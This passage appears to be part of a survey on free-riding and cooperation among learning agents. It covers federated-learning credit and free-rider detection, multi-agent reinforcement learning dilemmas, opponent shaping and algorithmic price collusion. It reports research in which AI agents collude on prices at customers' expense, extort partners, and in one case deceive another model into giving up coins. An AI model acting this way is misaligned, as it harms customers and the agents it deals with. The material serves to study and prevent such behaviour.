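Suppose A brings 100 data points and B brings 25. The model's accuracy is 0.90 with A's data, 0.80 with B's and 0.91 with both. If A joins first, it adds 0.90 and B adds 0.01. If B joins first, it adds 0.80 and A adds 0.11. Each party's credit is its average over the two orders, which is 0.505 for A and 0.405 for B and sums to the full 0.91. A supplied four times as much data but gets only about a quarter more credit, because the first few data points raise accuracy the most.

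B can exploit this by registering twice and submitting the same 25 points under both names. The second copy adds nothing, yet B's combined share rises to about 0.54 and A's drops to 0.37. The Shapley value counts each registered name as a separate participant, so the server needs some way to detect copies.

It also takes a lot of computation. The exact value requires a separate model for every subset of participants, and thirty participants have more than a billion subsets. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) raises the same objection to the extra rounds of training. The server must also have test data to measure accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues raise a different objection, that the fairness guarantees assume participants are already willing to contribute the data they have, when this willingness is what is in doubt.

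### Holmström's theorem on teams

Shapley payments divide the whole result among the members. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) studied rules that always divide a team's whole output among its members, based only on that output and not on who did what. Suppose each member chooses how hard to work, and effort is costly. Holmström proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no such rule makes the efficient efforts, those that maximize output minus the cost of effort, a Nash equilibrium.

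Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof, which rests on a simple count. At the efficient efforts, a little more work by any member adds as much output as it costs. A member who slackens just enough to lower output by a small amount ε therefore saves about ε in effort, and the rule must cut that member's share by at least that much to deter it. But output doesn't show which of the n members slackened, so the rule has to cut everyone's share by about ε, or nε in total. The shares must add up to the output, so together they can fall by only ε. With two or more members the cuts are too small, and somebody gains by slackening.

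The team can prevent slacking if members' shares don't have to add up to the total output. Suppose two members each put in effort worth 30 and together produce 100. An outsider pays each of them 40 if output reaches 100 and nothing if it falls short, and keeps the rest. A member who slacks then loses 40 and saves at most 30. Holmström concluded that firms with a partly separate owner have an advantage over partnerships that share out everything they make. The threat to withhold payment is hard to keep, because after a shortfall the members would rather divide what they produced. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives repeated interaction as the other standard remedy.

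Withholding model quality escapes the theorem mainly because Karimireddy and colleagues let the server see each participant's contribution, so it can punish one participant without punishing the others. The punishment is also wasteful, as the theorem requires, because a participant that holds back gets a worse model than the server could give it for free, and nobody else receives the difference. The server acts as the outsider, and the remedy works only if the server keeps to its announced rule.

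Effort can be inefficient even when Holmström's theorem doesn't apply, as the 225 points in the example show. No rule that rewards participants only with accuracy could get A to collect all 159 points, because A would do better by leaving, but a payment from B to A could. Procaccia and colleagues report that the payments designed in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, by Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, balance exactly and still produce the best total, provided that everyone's data are interchangeable. Holmström's theorem allows this because the payments depend on individual contributions.

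All this assumes that the contributions are real. If B could send 58 invented points and still receive the full model, the server would be in the same position as Holmström's team, able to observe only the overall result.

### Faked contributions

Free-riders can easily fake an update, and *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) lists several ways to do it in federated learning among organisations. A free-rider can send random numbers. A cleverer method is to subtract the previous shared model from the current one and send the difference, which looks like a real update because it is the average of everyone's updates from the last round. Adding a little noise stops several free-riders from sending identical copies. Contracts between the organisations may require them to train, but a contract doesn't show whether they did.

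One way to detect faked training is to check how the parameters changed. Real training takes many small steps, and in each step some parameters change more than the average. A participant reports how often this happened to each parameter in one layer of the network. Real training produces a range of counts, while a fake made in a single step produces only zero and the maximum.

An earlier version of this method added up the counts over all rounds, so a participant could build up a good record and then stop working. Nakamura had 30 per cent of participants stop working after two honest rounds. The test used the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector catches every free-rider and accuses nobody else. Against free-riders that copied the last change in the common model, the earlier version scored about 0.2 or lower in five of eight settings.

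Nakamura's own method judges each round separately. The server builds the fake reports a free-rider could make from past models, and checks which participants' reports resemble them or stand out from the rest. The method scored at least 0.90 on average in 39 of 40 settings, including tests against a new attack that Nakamura designed to imitate the small steps of real training.

These are good results, but they come from tests of known attacks, one at a time, with free-riders in the minority. A free-rider may also do some real work. In *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026), one participant in five duplicates a tiny dataset until it is as large as everyone else's. A server that only counts data points would not detect this. The paper's method, which needs no test data, usually detects the free-rider from the middle of training onwards.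 Earlier in training, it misses the free-rider more often and sometimes flags an honest participant, so a group that expelled members at the first alarm would lose some honest ones.

### Rewards when nobody can check

A server can try to make honest work the most profitable choice instead of trying to detect fake data. Several recent schemes do this by comparing participants with one another. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores each dataset by how well it predicts the others. To score a participant when the data are single numbers, the mechanism picks one number at random from the other participants' data. It then uses the participant's own submission to estimate what share of the others' remaining numbers are at or below that number, and the penalty is the square of the error. Since the mechanism already makes the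 best estimate that honest data allow, a participant can't expect to lower its penalty by altering its data, though adding more honest data does lower it.

Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. The equilibrium is exact if the server knows in advance how likely different patterns of data are. Otherwise it is approximate, and the error shrinks as the data grow. In tests on text and images, participants that padded their data with samples from generative models received larger penalties than honest ones. But the proof assumes that all the data come from the same source, so a hospital with unusual patients could look dishonest even if the group needs its records most.

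In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) reward agreement between pairs of participants. Each participant reports, for example, whether training moved each model parameter up or down. A pair earns 1 if their reports on the same parameter match, and loses 1 if their reports on two different parameters match. This penalty removes any reward for agreeing by chance.

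Suppose "up" and "down" are equally likely to be right and each honest participant is right 80 per cent of the time. Two honest reports match 68 per cent of the time if they are on the same parameter and 50 per cent of the time if they are on different parameters. The expected reward is the difference, 0.18. A participant that guesses, or always reports "up", earns 0. A participant that reverses every answer earns −0.18 with an honest partner but 0.18 with a partner that also reverses every answer. If a fraction f of the others reverse their answers, an honest participant expects 0.18(1 − 2f), which is positive only if f is below one half. Witt and colleagues prove that honesty is advantageous as long as fewer than half of the participants deviate.

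The proof also assumes that participants make their mistakes independently, and collusion breaks this assumption. If one member of a clique trains and the others copy its reports, two members paired together always match, and each earns 0.5 instead of 0.18. A member paired with an outsider still earns 0.18. Even a small clique therefore earns more by copying than by honest work, and most of its members don't have to train.

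Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, address copying directly with Gauntlet, a system that pays strangers to help train a language model. A program called a validator applies a small part of each update to the model and measures how much the model's prediction error falls:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the error on a random sample of data, θ is the current model, Δ is the update and β is a small step size. The validator also assigns each participant its own slice of data to train on. A real update should reduce the error more on that slice than on other data, while a copied one should not. Payment rises with the square of how far a participant's score is above the lowest, so one participant ten points above the lowest earns as much as a hundred participants one point above it. This removes most of the reward for registering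 many times.

The system works on a large scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. At least 70 participants took part, each expected to have at least eight high-end Nvidia chips. They were not vetted and could leave freely. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. It rejected some updates for poor quality or suspected copying, and others because it accepted at most 20 per round. The trained model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

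Anyone can download the finished model, so access to it can't serve as a reward. Participants instead earned tokens from a blockchain, which means the scheme doesn't have to divide its output among its members and Holmström's theorem doesn't apply. Participants had to trust the validators but not one another. Validators put down a deposit that they can lose for dishonesty, and in the 2025 version, the validator with the largest deposit chose whose updates counted.

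## Reinforcement learners that share a resource

The calculations about federated learning assume that participants know their costs and work out how much to contribute. Agents can also end up free-riding without doing this. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such agents share an environment, and each learns from its own reward or a shared one.

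### Why separate learners defect

In the four-agent example from the first section, withholding a finding always earns an agent 2 more than sharing it, so a learner that tries both comes to withhold more often. Only the other agents benefit from sharing, and the learner doesn't learn from their rewards. Retaliation could make sharing worthwhile, but at the start of training no agent has learned to retaliate.

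Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, measured this pull toward defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Defecting always earns 1 more in the current round. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, it also loses 2 in the next round. Cooperating is then better for any agent whose d, the weight it puts on the next round, is above 0.5. The researchers set d at 0.96 and let agents remember the previous round, yet pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round over 50 training runs, which is almost constant defection. Under the folk theorem, players this patient can sustain cooperation, but these learners rarely learned to do so. Separate learners don't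 always defect, though, and some pricing programs have learned to keep prices high.

A second difficulty with learning in a group is that most reinforcement learning methods assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same results on average. When every agent is learning, this assumption fails because each agent's environment includes the others' changing behaviour. An agent may learn that restraint benefits it while its neighbours are also restrained, but they may have stopped by the time it adjusts.

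### Cooperation that takes many steps

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that real cooperation is not a single move, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but a pattern of behaviour over time that agents must first learn to carry out. They built two games for pairs of agents. In one, Gathering, the agents pick apples that reappear after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward in itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce and rarely when they were plentiful.

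Patient agents fired more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. In the four-agent example, patience made sharing easier to sustain, but those agents were already retaliating against withholders. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is the hardest skill to learn. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves get more reward by catching prey together. Larger networks made the wolves more cooperative, because coordinating was the harder skill.

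### Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, moved to groups of five and used two games that have since become standard tests. Each apple is worth 1 in both. In Harvest, the chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
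|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

A game lasts 1,000 steps. If the agents take every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the next game, so the group does best when everyone leaves some apples in each patch. But an agent that leaves an apple may lose it to another agent.

In Cleanup, waste keeps building up in a river away from the field where apples grow. The apples grow more slowly as the waste spreads, and stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the river. The game starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow, so someone has to leave the field to clean it, which benefits everyone in the field. A pool of findings resembles Cleanup because it depends on agents doing work for the group, although findings, unlike apples, can be copied.

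Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained groups of two to seven agents in Harvest. Groups of up to four kept the apples growing, but larger groups stripped the field. Whoever picks an apple gets all of its value, while the loss from slower regrowth is spread over the group, so each agent bears less of that loss as the group grows. In one Cleanup group, three of the seven agents cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared and came back only when the apples stopped growing.

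A lasting supply of apples doesn't prove that the agents are cooperating. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work on a version of Harvest where agents can temporarily remove one another, as in Gathering. By its account, the apples lasted because agents learned to shut out their rivals, leaving fewer agents to eat them. If several agents did this together in a collective, they would violate the third condition of stability, that no subgroup gains by colluding against the rest.

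### Mixing rewards

The most direct remedy is to make each agent care about the others' rewards. If r is an agent's own reward and t is a number between 0 and 1, it learns from

r′ = (1 − t)r + t × (group mean).

The agent is selfish when t is 0, and all agents have the same goal when t is 1. In the four-agent example, sharing lowers the agent's own reward by 2 but raises the group's total by 1, which raises the mean by 0.25. Sharing is worthwhile only if 0.25t is at least 2(1 − t), so t must be at least 0.89. At that threshold, the agent gives its own reward a weight of one third and each of the other three agents' rewards a weight of two ninths. Larger groups need less mixing if a finding helps every member. With eleven agents and the same individual gains and losses, t need only be 0.73.

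Willis and colleagues measured how much mixing Harvest and Cleanup require. They began with seven agents that had already learned to be selfish and gradually reduced the share of its own reward that each agent kept, splitting the rest equally among the others. The table gives the largest share at which the group performed as well as it could, and converts it to t:

| Game | Share of own reward kept | Equivalent t |
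|---|---|---|
| Four agents sharing findings | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Harvest, seven agents | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Cleanup, seven agents | 0.25 | 0.88 |

In Harvest, the group's total reward rose from 295 to 540 when the share fell from 0.33 to 0.29. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned full-time and never picked an apple, so its reward came from its portion of what the others picked. Slightly less mixing could also work when the agents hadn't already learned to act selfishly.

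Under complete mixing, an agent earns the group's reward whatever it does, so it gets little information about whether its own actions helped and may become lazy. Hughes and colleagues add that a group's total reward may be unavailable for privacy reasons, and that agents trained on it depend too closely on their particular partners. In 2026, group rewards were also raised as a possible cause of self-sacrifice among OpenAI's agents.

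How rewards are mixed partly determines whether an agent still has an independent objective. If developers change the reward during training, the agent loses most of that independence at the levels in the table. Willis and colleagues describe mixing as a contract under which agents exchange part of their rewards. A selfish agent might sign such a contract, much as a person might buy shares in a competitor, but its reward would still depend on how the others score.

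The contract would also have to be worth signing. In the four-agent example it is, because if one agent stays out, the other three gain nothing by sharing among themselves, so the pool closes and the outsider gets 0 instead of 1. In the group of eleven, however, the other ten would keep sharing under a contract with t at 0.75. An outsider that could still read their findings would get 10 a round, compared with 8 for signing, so each agent would have a reason to free-ride by leaving the others to sign.

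### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues tried a remedy from behavioural economics, where Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes. For agent i in a group of N, with sums over all the other agents j, the formula is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term lowers the agent's utility when others are ahead of it (roughly envy), and the β term lowers it when the agent is ahead (roughly guilt).

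In the four-agent example, a lone withholder gets 3 while the others get 0, so its utility is 3 − 3β. Sharing would give it 1, so guilt makes it share if β is at least two thirds. At that value, an agent ahead of everyone weighs its own reward at one third and each of the others' at two ninths, as it would with t at 0.89. Unlike t, guilt operates only while the agent is ahead, so it can't get sharing started. If everybody withholds, an agent that shares alone loses 2 and falls behind the others, so any envy makes it still worse off.

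Agents in Harvest and Cleanup earn rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which each reward counts for less as it gets older. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values aren't comparable with the two thirds above, because each apple stays in the running total for many steps.

In Cleanup, guilt worked well and envy made no difference. Groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members clean regularly. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples. It fined agents that picked too many, and each fine reduced its own reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50. The group lost a huge amount of reward to these fines.

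Both feelings, if one can call them that, worked mainly by giving agents quick feedback. Over-picking hurts the group much later, when agents can't easily connect the loss with its cause, whereas inequality appears at once. When the researchers delayed this feedback, the benefit disappeared.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and guilt works only if most of the group has it. Envy works with fewer agents, but in a separate two-player game, envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples without gaining any themselves. An inequity-averse agent's objective is no longer independent of how the others fare, and it doesn't always favor their welfare.

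### Shaping how a partner learns

Foerster and colleagues changed how the agents learn without changing their goals. Their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), makes each agent account for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including a potential partner.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine the two agents' behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ the total reward each can expect. An ordinary learner moves its parameters in the direction that most increases its own reward:

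change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, and δ is the size of the step. LOLA instead asks what V₁ will be after the other agent has taken a learning step of its own, of size η. This adds a second term:

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1 would benefit if agent 2 changed its behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can change the direction of agent 2's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 benefits if agent 2 cooperates more, and it can bring this about by cooperating only after agent 2 has cooperated. The second term therefore pushes agent 1 towards reciprocity.

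Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation, and 81 per cent of agents learned something like tit-for-tat, compared with 21 per cent of ordinary learners. When agents had to estimate the gradients from play, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17. In the Coin Game, an agent loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour.

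Foerster and colleagues also asked whether a selfish agent would choose to learn this way. Switching from ordinary learning to LOLA raised an agent's average reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against an ordinary learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. A more elaborate version that anticipated LOLA's shaping did worse than LOLA against a LOLA agent, averaging −1.17. Among these three learning rules, neither agent gains by abandoning LOLA once both use it.

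Each agent's objective remains independent, because V₁ contains only its own reward and V₂ is used only to predict how the other agent will learn. For the same reason, nothing in LOLA favours a fair result. An agent in the same prisoner's dilemma might always defect after its partner defects, but cooperate only 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates then averages −1.8, compared with −2 if it always defects. A patient partner therefore does best by cooperating, and the first agent averages −0.6. Game theorists call such a strategy extortion. An ordinary learner can give in to it because doing so improves its own reward.

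LOLA also has each agent assume that the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

### Shaping at the scale of language models

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out than what the agent would expect on average in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a positive advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

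A₁(t) + c × A₂(t) × [dA₁(t−1) + d²A₁(t−2) + …]

where c is a positive constant. The bracket records how well agent 1 has done recently. If it has done well, training reinforces actions that also help agent 2. If it has done badly, the sign flips and training reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. This builds something like tit-for-tat into the way the agent learns.

Piche and colleagues first showed that the problem occurs in language models. Every open model they trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, including those that began by cooperating, became greedy in all three games. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide coins over several rounds. Their hidden rock-paper-scissors hands determine which of them values each coin at 10 and which at 1. They exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. They earn the most together by being honest about their hands and giving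 the coins to the agent that values them more.

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum-of-rewards agent with ordinary learner | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with ordinary learner | 26.2 | 30.0 |
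| Advantage Alignment agent with sum-of-rewards agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training agents on the sum of their rewards, which amounts to complete mixing, gives the best result if all of them are trained this way, but a single selfish agent ruins it. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earn less joint reward but lose little to selfish partners. They also take somewhat more than their share from generous ones.

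The researchers then trained selfish agents against fixed opponents. Against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason briefly, the selfish agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up coins. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training also requires access to the other agent's advantages, which rival developers have little reason to reveal. All the games had two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the formula extends to larger groups by adding a term for each other agent. But retaliation is harder to target in larger groups. In a common pool,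 for example, an agent that stops sharing punishes everybody. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) considers only two players because an agent then knows who defected and can punish only that player.

Results from other methods at this scale confirm that agents can use shaping to extort others. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model learned to shape its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent received 0.1 a round, less than it would have received from mutual defection. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, ordinary learners roughly broke even, while the shaper won 0.99 a round out of a possible 1. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method that steers the other agent's beliefs towards cooperation or confusion, depending on the reward.

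### Working out who the partner is

Extortion may nevertheless lead to cooperation when both sides attempt it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. Nobody told it which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the moves and adapt during the game. Adapting to earlier events without changing parameters is called in-context learning, and language models do it too.

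Agents trained this way ended up cooperating. Weis and colleagues took the process apart to find out why:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner and adopt the best response within a game.
2. A second agent trained against this one learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner can be pushed into cooperating on bad terms.
3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative.

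Training with varied partners was essential for cooperation. Agents that trained only with another learner defected, as did agents that received a description of their partner at the start and so had nothing to infer. This approach keeps each agent's objective independent and, unlike Advantage Alignment, doesn't require access to other agents' rewards. However, someone must supply the mixture of partners, and the published tests cover only two-player games.

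Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they encounter varied behaviour in training. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) gives one reason for doubt. It tested language models on decisions that depend on what others decide, and found that extra history helped mainly when it contained a clear trend. A model that extends trends can adapt to a steady partner, but it may misjudge one that changes course in response to it.

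### Unfamiliar partners

A collective that admits new members needs agents that can cooperate with strangers, but agents that learn together often develop habits that work only with each other. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) illustrates this with a game of tag in which two chasers share the reward for catching a runner. Ordinary learners did well with their training partners, but some had learned to free-ride despite the shared reward, letting their partner do the work, and their results fell sharply with a new partner. Agents trained with the paper's method did slightly worse in training but better with new partners, including free-riders.

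Willis and colleagues took Harvest and Cleanup from Melting Pot, a collection of games that tests this ability by placing agents among partners they have never met. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes a Melting Pot contest that drew 23 teams and tested the finalists' agents in 51 unseen scenarios. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests language models in versions of Harvest and Cleanup whose environments keep changing, and none of the leading models in its tests fully solved either game. One agent in the Cleanup version reasoned, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

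### Tipping points in learning

Most of these experiments report how much a group cooperated at the end of training. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) argue that this misses how groups come to cooperate and how easily they could stop. They propose combining multi-agent reinforcement learning with the study of how cooperation evolves. Reinforcement learning has more capable agents and richer environments than evolutionary models, whose agents usually just copy successful neighbours. But its simulations take a lot of computation and are noisy and hard to interpret, while evolutionary models are simple enough to analyse completely.

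A set of equations can describe reinforcement learning once the noise is averaged out, which connects it to models of evolving populations. An equation for how common each type becomes in an evolving population can also describe how often a single learner chooses each action.

Barfuss and colleagues show this with two agents playing a public goods game in an environment that can collapse. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse in a round. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 a round until the environment recovers, with a 1 per cent chance of recovery each round. When d is below 0.7, the agents always learn to defect, and when it is above 0.85, they always learn to cooperate. In between, what they learn depends on where they start.

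Cooperation also depends on the group's past. When the researchers slowly raised d while the agents kept learning, the agents switched from defecting to cooperating at about 0.83. When the researchers lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating until d fell to about 0.7. A collective that has stopped cooperating may therefore need better conditions to start again than it needed to keep going.

Near the boundary, two learning runs that began almost identically appeared to settle after about 180 steps. They stayed there for more than 200 further steps before one moved to cooperation and the other to defection. Anyone running a short test would have judged both stable. Barfuss and colleagues think it highly likely that larger systems behave in similar ways, but when and how they do so is still unknown. Little is known about cooperation among large numbers of reinforcement learners.

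## Collusion between agents, from pricing to joint tasks

The agents in Harvest and Cleanup struggled to cooperate even though all of them would have benefited. Some pricing agents, however, have learned without any help to cooperate with their competitors at their customers' expense. These sellers, like a well-run cartel, can meet the first two conditions of stability while failing the third. Other agents have colluded against their own teammates or against the people who set their rules.

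### How pricing agents learn to collude

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simulated sellers learn their prices through Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation and an action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each action the agent sees its reward r and the new situation s′, and updates that one entry:

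new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + d × (highest entry for s′)]

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and d is again the weight on the next round. The term with d lets an agent learn that an action with a high immediate reward leads to a bad situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes.

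In the main experiment, two sellers set their prices at the same moment in each period, and each unit costs them 1. Their products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller takes many of its rival's customers but not all of them. Each agent chooses among 15 prices and remembers both prices from the previous period, which gives its table 3,375 entries. The market's demand formula produces these profits per period:

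| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.93, the monopoly price | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A cuts its price to 1.66 while B charges 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price is what one owner of both firms would charge. If a price cut led to competitive prices in every later round, it would be profitable only for a seller whose d is below about 0.4.

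Calvano and colleagues studied pricing agents that could not communicate and had not been told how demand worked or instructed to collude. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the agents captured on average between 70 and 90 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. In the combination studied most closely, the average was 85 per cent over 1,000 runs. Adding sellers reduced the collusion, but a good deal of it remained with three or four.

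High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might simply have failed to learn that price cuts are profitable. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning sellers held back output even when they had no memory and so couldn't punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked the agents' strategies. In about half the runs, each agent's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average an agent lost only 0.2 per cent by not playing the best reply. When they lowered d to 0.35, the share of the gap fell to 16 per cent, most of which could come from rounding to the available prices. When one agent cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, then both gradually returned to their old prices. This is more forgiving than the permanent retaliation in the four-agent example.

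The agents learned slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average to settle in a mid-range setting. That is about 97 years for a firm that changes its price every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. The long training may help explain why these agents colluded while Foerster and colleagues' ordinary learners, which were also patient and remembered one round, nearly always defected. It also led economists to doubt that firms would ever use such programs.

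### Language models that set prices

Language models remove that doubt because they need no training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, run rival firms in essentially the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote down plans and insights for its next turn. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of who the competitor was.

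The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In one set they reminded the agent not to undermine profitability, and in the other they pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the profit reminder, which led to roughly monopoly profits and sometimes to prices above the monopoly level. The pattern held when the researchers added noise to demand, made the firms unequal, or used GPT-5.2, a much later model. Groups of Claude agents have also fixed prices in Anthropic's experiments.

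Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They took three sentences in which agents had planned to avoid a price war, replaced other agents' plans with each one early in a run, and let the market continue. The agents given these sentences then set substantially higher prices. Agents also cut their prices after a competitor did, and this reaction faded over several periods, much as it did with the Q-learners.

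So an agent that writes down a fear of price wars does charge more because of it. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so that fear doesn't explain most of the high pricing. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), a later pilot, points to another cause. Cahyono ran five such markets with GPT-6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, and in three of them the firms settled into a band around the monopoly price. When Cahyono replaced one firm with a fresh agent, prices rose above the band, because the new agents started near the price ceiling given in their instructions. Rewards and punishments can't explain why agents start above the monopoly price, since no rival has reacted to them yet, though retaliation may help keep prices from falling later.

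These findings are a problem for regulators because, as Calvano and colleagues note, competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, and the agents made none. A manager might also innocently write the kind of wording that raised prices. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

### Learners that cannot keep prices high

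Whether agents collude depends on how they learn. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that a broad class of learners ends up at competitive prices. They call an action δ-dominated if a single alternative would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, in the long run, it almost never plays such actions, whatever the other agents do. Formally, for every small ε there is a δ such that, once play has gone on long enough, the chance that the learner played a δ-dominated action in a randomly chosen round is at most ε.

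The core of the proof is a chain of eliminations:

1. Suppose one action pays less than some alternative whatever the others do. It then does worse in every round, so a domination-avoiding agent all but stops playing it.
2. Some other actions paid well only against the actions that have now disappeared. They begin to do worse in almost every round, so the agents drop them too.
3. The process repeats. Because the game has finitely many actions, it ends after finitely many steps, and the agents play everything it removes in a vanishing share of rounds.

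In the pricing market, sellers abandon the highest prices first, because a slightly lower price earns more whatever the rival charges. Once both sellers have abandoned the top price, the next one down becomes a bad choice for the same reason. They also abandon very low prices. Nisan and Zerah show that the remaining prices all differ from the competitive price by at most twice the largest gap between neighbouring prices.

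The elimination result holds for any finite game and any number of agents, provided all of them are domination-avoiding. The pricing result is narrower. It requires two sellers with equal costs and equally good products, the demand formula Calvano and colleagues used, and a finite list of prices that includes some above and some below the competitive price. It also applies only to the long run and sets no limit on how long high prices might last before then. In simulations, though, two standard learning methods reached competitive prices within a million rounds.

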